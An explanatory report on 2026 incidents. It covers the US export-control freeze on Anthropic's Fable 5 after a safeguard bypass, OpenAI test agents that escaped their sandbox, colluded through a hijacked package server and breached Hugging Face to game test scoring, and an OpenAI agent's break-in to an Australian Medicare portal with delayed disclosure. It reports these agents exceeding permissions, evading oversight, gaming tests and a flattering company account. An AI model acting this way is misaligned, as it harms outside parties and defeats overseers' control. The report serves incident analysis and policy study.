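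The newest channel was not yet operating. An executive order of 2 June gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. This period would therefore precede a limited release like Glasswing, which may itself come well before a public one. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualify, according to Pillsbury. The order did not give the government a way to stop a release, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) points out.

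Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order, when officials still had 53 days to design the framework. But several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and nobody objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic also says the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

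### From Amazon's report to the restoration

Amazon's researchers found a way to word requests that got Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to demonstrate how an attacker could use a flaw. They promptly told Anthropic. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers this kind of finding, but neither has said whether the report was made under that agreement.

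The government learned of the weakness when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

| Date in 2026 (Washington time) | Event |
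|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to some Glasswing partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent; Amazon shares its report with officials that night |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls |
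| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 13–16 June | The two sides talk by phone and then in Washington, without agreement |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

An administration official told Axios that officials had talked with Anthropic for hours, starting early on Friday, to try to get it to pull the model, but Anthropic's side says the 1 p.m. call came without warning. Customers had less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown. Willison (2026), a programmer, had a script send Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and the script got its last reply shortly before 9.58 p.m.

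### Whom the order affected

The government barred foreigners from using the models, though some accounts say it withdrew them altogether. Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic describes the order the same way in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans in the United States could still lawfully have used Fable 5. But the order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

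The first version is an understandable mistake, because officials had demanded a complete withdrawal that afternoon. The June order gave them no power to recall a model, and export law let them restrict only foreign access. They may well have expected a ban on foreign access to have the same result.

This use of export law was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other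 departments, and that this one had no interagency review (S&P Global (2026)). Fewer people therefore had to look at the evidence, and TRAINS presumably had no formal part in the decision.

The ban also hurt defenders. The researcher Helen Toner told the Financial Times that it kept foreign governments from using the models just when allies were supposed to be using them for cyber defence. The 26 June exemption helped only some American organisations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners.

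### What each side knew on 12 June

Anthropic had to guess what evidence the order was based on. Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern, and the company says officials had described the evidence only orally. By Friday night, Anthropic had read a report it believed to be the basis of the order. The report was evidently Amazon's, and Anthropic could have received it from Amazon before the government did.

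The officials also had Amazon's report and had asked the NSA about it. A White House official told Politico that they felt they had "proof" (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not describe the evaluation. Less than a day had passed between Jassy's call and the 90-minute deadline, so officials may have been relying partly on earlier tests of the models.

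Government officials may have had information that Anthropic lacked. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Fox Business reports that these companies had also found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one such finding. If the other companies also gave the government their findings, Anthropic was responding to only part of the case against it.

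A second concern, unrelated to Amazon, was possible Chinese access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the government acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic could not have settled that concern by fixing Fable 5. The suspicion would also help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is a poor reason to restrict a model with fewer safeguards. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

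### Why they disagreed about the danger

Anthropic compared what an attacker could get through the weakness with what was available from other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable models, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked only what defenders normally ask. Anthropic ran the tests and chose Moussouris to read the report, but the government could easily check Anthropic's claim because it had Amazon's report and could get access to the other models.

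Officials maintained that the weakness gave access to dangerous abilities. They had reason to worry even if the flaws in Amazon's report were minor. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public, and that safeguards made Fable 5 an exception. Within two days of its release, researchers had got past one of those safeguards. An official who believed Anthropic's warnings might reasonably have worried more about what others would find next than about what Amazon had already found.

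Anthropic replied that every model has narrow weaknesses of this kind. It had layered several safeguards and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could trace misuse. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Amazon's report could not establish how much a narrow weakness reveals about the chance of a universal jailbreak, which is a matter of judgement.

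A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details of what to fix.

### Would a procedure have prevented the suspension?

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames a lack of standard processes, along with legal complexity and obstacles to sharing information. Government and industry, she writes, had no shared factual basis and made up the rules as they went, in a "pickup game". (She proposes a permanent centre for sharing AI threat information, which a later section examines.)

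The events of the first day support her view. The government set a 90-minute deadline for a problem it had not described. The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic's leaders could be reached. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A duty officer on each side and a log of calls would have settled this dispute.

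But the two sides did have contact at the highest level that Friday. Shortly before the government imposed the controls, Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a "bad decision". The events of the following days also offer little support for Hersman's view. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by the next day with the controls still in place. By then both sides had had Amazon's report for days, so missing facts no longer explain much of the disagreement. Fable 5 had also been through something like the procedure that the June order promised, with notice to the government and official testing before release. Neither step had produced agreement on how serious a weakness would have to be before the model came off the market.

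A procedure could still have made the first day less drastic. For example, CAISI could have had 72 hours to test Amazon's requests on Fable 5 and several competing models while Anthropic temporarily blocked requests of that type. Officials would then have had results from their own testers, and hundreds of millions of people could have kept using the model in the meantime. If CAISI had confirmed Anthropic's results, the government would have found a ban harder to justify. But the suspected Chinese access would have remained an issue, as would the question of who decides when the two sides interpret the same result differently. A procedure only for sharing information would probably have delayed the suspension by a few days and perhaps narrowed it, but preventing it would also have required an agreed threshold for action.

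The settlement is compatible with either view. After two weeks of joint work, Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the government's testers were closer to Anthropic's view than to Lutnick's. But only Anthropic has made CAISI's opinion public, and Anthropic still regards Amazon's finding as minor. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that the changes had mattered (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

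### What they have agreed since

On 30 June Anthropic committed to giving the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It will also notify officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and send them its threat reports before publication. It will take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order sets up, and it is creating a team to watch for jailbreak reports day and night. In his letter ending the controls, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW.

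These commitments mostly concern what Anthropic tells the government, but the trouble in June was largely with what the government told Anthropic. The published terms do not require officials to show a developer their evidence or give it a minimum time to respond. Anthropic's promise to notify officials "quickly" also sets no specific deadline.

In a separate project to address the missing threshold, Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. It judges what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities against the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that let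 a model discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, but would add nothing now that every scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding scores zero for added ability, and under the draft rules the scoring stops there, at CJS-0. An official who thought the weakness gave access to the full abilities of Mythos would give it the maximum of four on the same question and continue scoring. With the scale, Anthropic and the official could at least see that they disagree about something they can test. The draft does not specify who decides if they still disagree afterwards.

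The arrangements for other developers are looser. On 26 June another AI company released its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a short-term step. In July Kessler still described the June order as the current framework and said he expected more rules. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary path.

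## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Eleven days after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed the agents to do this. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit software flaws, on machines that were supposed to have no direct internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July without knowing who the intruder was. OpenAI's own logs recorded most of the break-in, but the company did not connect them to the breach until 20 July.

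### What each company knew, day by day

The dates for OpenAI come mainly from the technical report it published on 26 August. The sources for Hugging Face's side are its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a later technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI's staff or logs had | Who told whom |
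|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing on record | Staff traced an alert to a test run whose agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| 5–6 July | Nothing on record | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server | OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about a flaw |
| 8–9 July | Nothing on record | Logs: agents had reached the internet and were asking one another for test material from Hugging Face | Nobody |
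| 10 July | Nothing on record | Logs: working login tokens for Hugging Face accounts, 14 in all, on the agents' message board | Nobody |
| 11–12 July | Apparently nothing yet | Logs: credentials for Hugging Face's own systems, the agents' commands, the files they took | Nobody |
| 13–15 July | An intruder had got in; Hugging Face cut off its access on 13 July | Logs: the agents' last steps inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face told the police by 16 July; the exact day is not public |
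| 16 July | The intruder was an autonomous agent; not whose, or which model | No change | Hugging Face told the public |
| 17 July | No change | Staff had heard of Hugging Face's breach | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data |
| 19 July | No change | An alert at 12.03 about attacks on OpenAI's own systems; staff began stopping the test at 17.37 | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The intruder came from OpenAI | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence |
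| 21 July | | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI's duty staff saw early signs of trouble but did not treat them as a danger to anyone else. The alert on 27 June led them to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a package server, an internal source of software to install, to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the server broke down under the agents' traffic, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that point about the agents' message board, which duty staff had noticed eight days earlier. These events support the conclusion in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*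 (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS.

OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software, Artifactory, on 6 July, a day after OpenAI's staff discovered the compromise. It contacted Hugging Face nine days after the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems. Part of the reason for the difference is that a software flaw has an obvious party to notify, its maker, and coordinated disclosure is a familiar procedure. OpenAI had no such procedure for agents that ignored the limits of a test.

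The break-in and all three of OpenAI's alerts came at a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests an earlier alert may have waited until Monday 13 July.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI made the first contact on 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It asked because it was a customer, not because it suspected its agents. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The time difference between California and UTC may explain the different dates.) It was another three days before either company knew of OpenAI's connection to the breach.

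The alert of 19 July was about agents in ExploitGym runs attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. It also said that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at Organization 1.

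OpenAI writes that the attacks on its own systems did not contribute to the Hugging Face breach. It therefore discovered its agents' part in the breach only because they attacked again, this time targeting OpenAI itself. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) gave a more flattering impression, writing that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". It did not give the date or explain that the break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert. Two weeks later, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had apparently not known its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it.

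There is no public evidence that the two security teams had a contact at each other's company before July. The companies did have a business relationship, since OpenAI used Hugging Face and had published datasets there. Neither has said whether the messages of 17 and 20 July went to an account manager, a personal acquaintance or the security address in Hugging Face's notice. The 20 July message got through, and the two companies matched their evidence within a day. OpenAI evidently also got a question through to Hugging Face on 17 July, but it was only about OpenAI's own data.

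### An intruder on one side, a test on the other

Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about what the intruder did. While fighting off the attack, it recovered some of the agents' logs from a computer they had been using as a base, and from these it reconstructed about 17,600 actions. But tracing either the base or the account at Organization 1 would have led an investigator to another victim. The base was a container, a sealed-off software environment, run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the account belonged to somebody whose password had leaked.

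In its notice, Hugging Face therefore considered that the model behind the attack might be either a company's online model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or one with published weights and no restrictions. Both possibilities were wrong. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards reduced. Hugging Face could hardly have recognised the research model's style, since no outsider had used it.

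OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its logs contained the agents' commands and reasoning, but it had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent's record could run to millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because ExploitGym has models attack software, a log full of attacks looked like a test going as planned. The agents' traffic also left through the package server, which had permission to fetch things from outside. OpenAI had software to scan models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly to monitor staff's coding work with its models, not research tests like this one.

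Hugging Face could not have found the cause alone, but OpenAI could have found it by searching its logs for Hugging Face's name on 17 July. OpenAI had reasons to look. Hugging Face's notice described a swarm of agents that seemed to run on software built for security research. OpenAI was running a swarm of agents on a security test, and 12 days earlier it had caught some of them taking over a server. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

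### The server name that would have joined them

The credentials, the account at Organization 1 and the name of OpenAI's package server all matched on 20 July. The server name would have been the best of the three to exchange earlier, because OpenAI's staff would have recognised it at once. They would have had to search their own files to recognise the credentials or the account. The server name was also harmless to send, unlike a working password.

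Hugging Face probably had the name by 17 July. It had run an AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events before it published its notice, though it has not said when it noticed this detail. If it had the name and did not react, it may not have been able to tell from the name who owned the machine. It may also have thought OpenAI was another victim whose server the intruder had used, like the container at Modal, but that would have been a good reason to call. Hugging Face could have sent one message to the half-dozen companies with models capable of such an attack, including OpenAI, asking whether the machine was theirs and whether somebody had broken into it, without accusing any of them.

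If Hugging Face had asked this on 17 July, when OpenAI was already in touch, the two companies would have connected their investigations three days sooner. The break-in at Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI would probably have stopped ExploitGym before 19 July, when its agents took control of a cluster of its own machines and read 956 stored secrets. The police could also have stopped looking for an unknown attacker.

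To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would have had to share different information, and sooner. At 9.41 on 10 July, one of its agents posted the 14 login tokens to the message board. It had found them in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site, where their owners had presumably left them by mistake. Just under 19 hours later, the agents first got secret data out of Hugging Face. If OpenAI had passed on the tokens that morning, Hugging Face could have cancelled them and watched for anybody trying to use them. But it still would not have known about the flaws in its systems, and the agents might have found other tokens, so a warning might only have slowed the agents down.

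OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face without permission before the July breach. On 26 May, agents in a separate research run used exposed tokens to create files and small programs on the site. OpenAI has found no connection between the two incidents and has not said when it discovered the May activity. A report to Hugging Face at the time would have given the two security teams a reason to exchange contacts. It would also have given Hugging Face a reason to think of OpenAI first when an unidentified agent appeared in July.

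### Police, agencies and other companies

Hugging Face wrote in its notice that it had reported the breach to law enforcement, but it did not name the agencies. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done until after the FBI was notified. That fits the dates OpenAI later published. The FBI therefore probably had the report for at least four days while nobody could identify the attacker.

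It is not publicly known who told the FBI about OpenAI's role, or when. On 21 July, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that it could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that day that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. Schneier asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and thinks the breach would have caused an international crisis if the agent had come from a Chinese company. In the days before 20 July, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a Chinese company as the source.

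Neither company's main account mentions CISA. Both companies could have used the JCDC mailbox, and if CISA had received Hugging Face's list of technical traces, it could have sent the list to the large AI developers it had met in Reston. Nobody has said whether Hugging Face tried to contact CISA. The company had extracted some indicators, but the notice of 16 July did not include them, so other firms could not compare them with their own logs.

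Most others learned of the case from the news. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, OT-ISAC, a centre for companies that run industrial equipment, published an advisory, *OpenAI Model Evaluation Leads to Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). It was for information only and confirmed no direct relevance to such equipment. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask for a briefing, and criticised the company for apparently failing to detect the activity as it happened.

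On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners, but gave no dates. When asked the next day whether there could be more, Altman answered, "There could be, yeah", according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026).

### What the outside investigators could see

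OpenAI brought in two kinds of outside help. CrowdStrike, a security firm, advised it and checked key findings, but has not published a report of its own. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, did publish one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their access in unusual detail:

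| What they asked about or used | What they got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days in three visits, from 29 July to 16 August | |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI | The agents' behaviour in May; the attacks on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Questions | Seven, about the models and what the agents did and why | How OpenAI investigated; whether its safeguards or its planned fixes were adequate |
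| Records | More than 70,000 messages and files from the message board; about 1,300 agents' transcripts | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; exact times for most of the agents' actions |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 worth of free use | The research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away |
| People | Conversations with nine researchers | |
| Publication | The right to describe the terms; 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning | Anything non-public that OpenAI chose to remove, such as details of how it had trained the research model |

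They took no payment, and they credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice to address gaps they had pointed out. They estimate that the final set of transcripts covers a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board between 7 and 13 July. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. There were so many transcripts that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Because that model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them, though they noticed no case of it.

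Hugging Face had correctly reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions but could only guess at their motive. It concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, because the only customer files they opened were five datasets that seemed to contain ExploitGym and similar material. This conclusion was probably partly wrong. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning in the transcripts and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

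The outside investigation was not meant to cover the flow of information. OpenAI's handling of the alerts on 27 June and 5 July falls within the investigation's dates but outside its seven questions. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of when its staff realised what had happened and what they told Hugging Face on 17 and 20 July. Hugging Face has not published its own record of those conversations. The technical report is more credible because it includes details that embarrass OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues had not seen it before publication and were not asked to confirm it.

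A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if necessary. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge in a footnote that while editing they kept in mind that a harsh experience might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to consider this risk.

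### New procedures and contacts

OpenAI has mostly changed how it raises alarms internally. It is extending the software that monitors its models' reasoning to cover training and test runs. The software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI is also writing rules on what behaviour staff must report to their superiors, including unauthorised messages between agents, and on who decides how to respond. Under such rules, the duty staff should have passed on the alert of 27 June.

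OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI tested its own system on an incident it had already studied, so this estimate may be optimistic.

The most useful change for Hugging Face may be access to OpenAI's models for defensive work. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because a log of an attack looks much like a request to carry one out. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives selected defenders fuller use of its models. The programme presumably also gives Hugging Face a contact at OpenAI, though neither company has published a named person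 or duty desk for future incidents.

According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue called for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences and for the details of the attack to be released so that others in the industry could study them. OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published long accounts, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's. JFrog published a post about its work with OpenAI on the flaws in Artifactory. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for an updated version credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Other companies that run the software can install the update without knowing anything about the agents.

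The new procedures are much vaguer about telling outsiders. OpenAI's plan will specify who decides on notifying affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for notifying them. If OpenAI's agents posted another company's login tokens on a Sunday, its staff would pause the run in about an hour under the plan, but the other company might still not have been told by Monday.

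## Late notice to the victims of AI agents, and the laws that set deadlines

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI emailed the Australian government to report that one of its AI agents had broken into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. The website publishes totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme, mostly for researchers. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, had not noticed the break-in, and OpenAI had known about it for about a month. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies could decide for themselves at the time whether to disclose such incidents.

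### The break-in at the Medicare portal

OpenAI had given an experimental model, not meant for release, a set of research questions to practise on. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. According to the company's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length, the model had trouble finding the figures, discovered a way to run commands on the Medicare server and searched the server's internal files for them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor.

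OpenAI's email arrived a little under 83 days after the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, places the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, also Australian time. Most accounts put the delay at 84 days because they count from 18 June, the date in San Francisco at the time of the break-in, to 10 September, the date in Australia when the email arrived.

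After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing old test and training runs and found the break-in. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Neither organisation knew about the break-in for the first 54 days, and OpenAI then knew for 29 days before Services Australia did.

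### The message and where it went

OpenAI sent its first notice to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for members of the public who want to report security flaws, although it had better contacts before the incident. It had a team in Australia, and the country had had an AI Safety Institute since early 2026. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Guardian, Marles said Altman had not mentioned the matter.

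The email was five paragraphs long and concerned a "security vulnerability". It explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, identified an affected page, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. This was enough for the agency's staff to find the flaw. They needed several days to get to it, though, and the news then moved slowly upwards:

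| September 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 10th, 2.42 a.m. | The email arrives |
| Friday 11th, 2.12 p.m. | The cyber security team finds it in the daily check of the inbox |
| Monday 14th | The team starts to test whether the flaw is real; the security chief tells other technology executives |
| Tuesday 15th | Testers confirm the flaw; the agency rates the impact "low", tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, at 5.26 p.m. and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
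| Wednesday 16th | The ASD contacts OpenAI's Australian team |
| Thursday 17th | Advisers to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, hear of it at a regular meeting |
| Saturday 19th | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| Thursday 24th | The public hears of it from Albanese |

The agency remained open to attack through the same flaw for more than five and a half days after OpenAI's email arrived. Its security operations centre works day and night, but the agency checked the inbox only once a day, and the weekend added two days to the delay. A telephone call to the centre would probably have saved most of that time. OpenAI had already taken a month to establish the facts, so it had no obvious reason not to call.

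The "low" rating may explain much of the delay after 15 September, because an official who knows only the rating has little reason to interrupt a minister. The rating fairly described the harm to the data, but the agency's scale measured damage and did not account for whether an incident was new. This was the first known case in Australia of an AI agent breaking into a government system on its own. Even the AI Safety Institute heard only after somebody in Gallagher's office asked whether the agency had involved it. Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, replied that his staff had been busy with verification and repair, and offered to get in touch the following week. The minister's aide pressed him, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

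OpenAI's email also reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials", a claim the company later had to revise. The briefing for Gallagher on 18 September repeated the assurance about credentials. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, without specifying which ones or whether they still worked. This was the most important detail to get right, because an agency that believes its passwords are safe has no reason to change them. The error is better evidence for contacting the server's owner sooner than for investigating longer, since 29 days of checking had not prevented it and an earlier exchange with the owner might have.

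Both sides also had publicity on their minds. On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff saw news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents abroad and wondered if the Medicare case would be next. McDonald consulted the agency's chief lawyer about how to approach OpenAI. He planned to ask the company to publish nothing without the agency's agreement. Services Australia spoke to OpenAI several times the next day. (The Guardian's reporting dates the agency's first contact to 22 September, which was the day set for a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.)

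### What OpenAI conceded in Sydney

OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology on 6 October at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where Altman had declined to appear. Kwon told the members that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

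This was a real concession because OpenAI gave up its earlier defence. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the company had attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts" and had wanted to give the agencies a complete account. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. It was also reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. If the review finds a victim from that month, even immediate notice will come almost a year after an agent entered their system.

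Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report breaches. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites, and that it would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner" if it had. The Straits Times took this as a dig at OpenAI. But that period would begin only when Anthropic discovered a break-in, and the events it disclosed this summer were already months old.

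### How long other victims waited

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Meta disclosed a breach on 5 August, and Google disclosed one around 19 September. The final comparison should keep four dates separate, since a company can be quick at one step and slow at another. A dash in the table means no date can be given with confidence.

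| Developer and victim | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Meta | – | – | – | 5 August |
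| Google | – | – | – | About 19 September |

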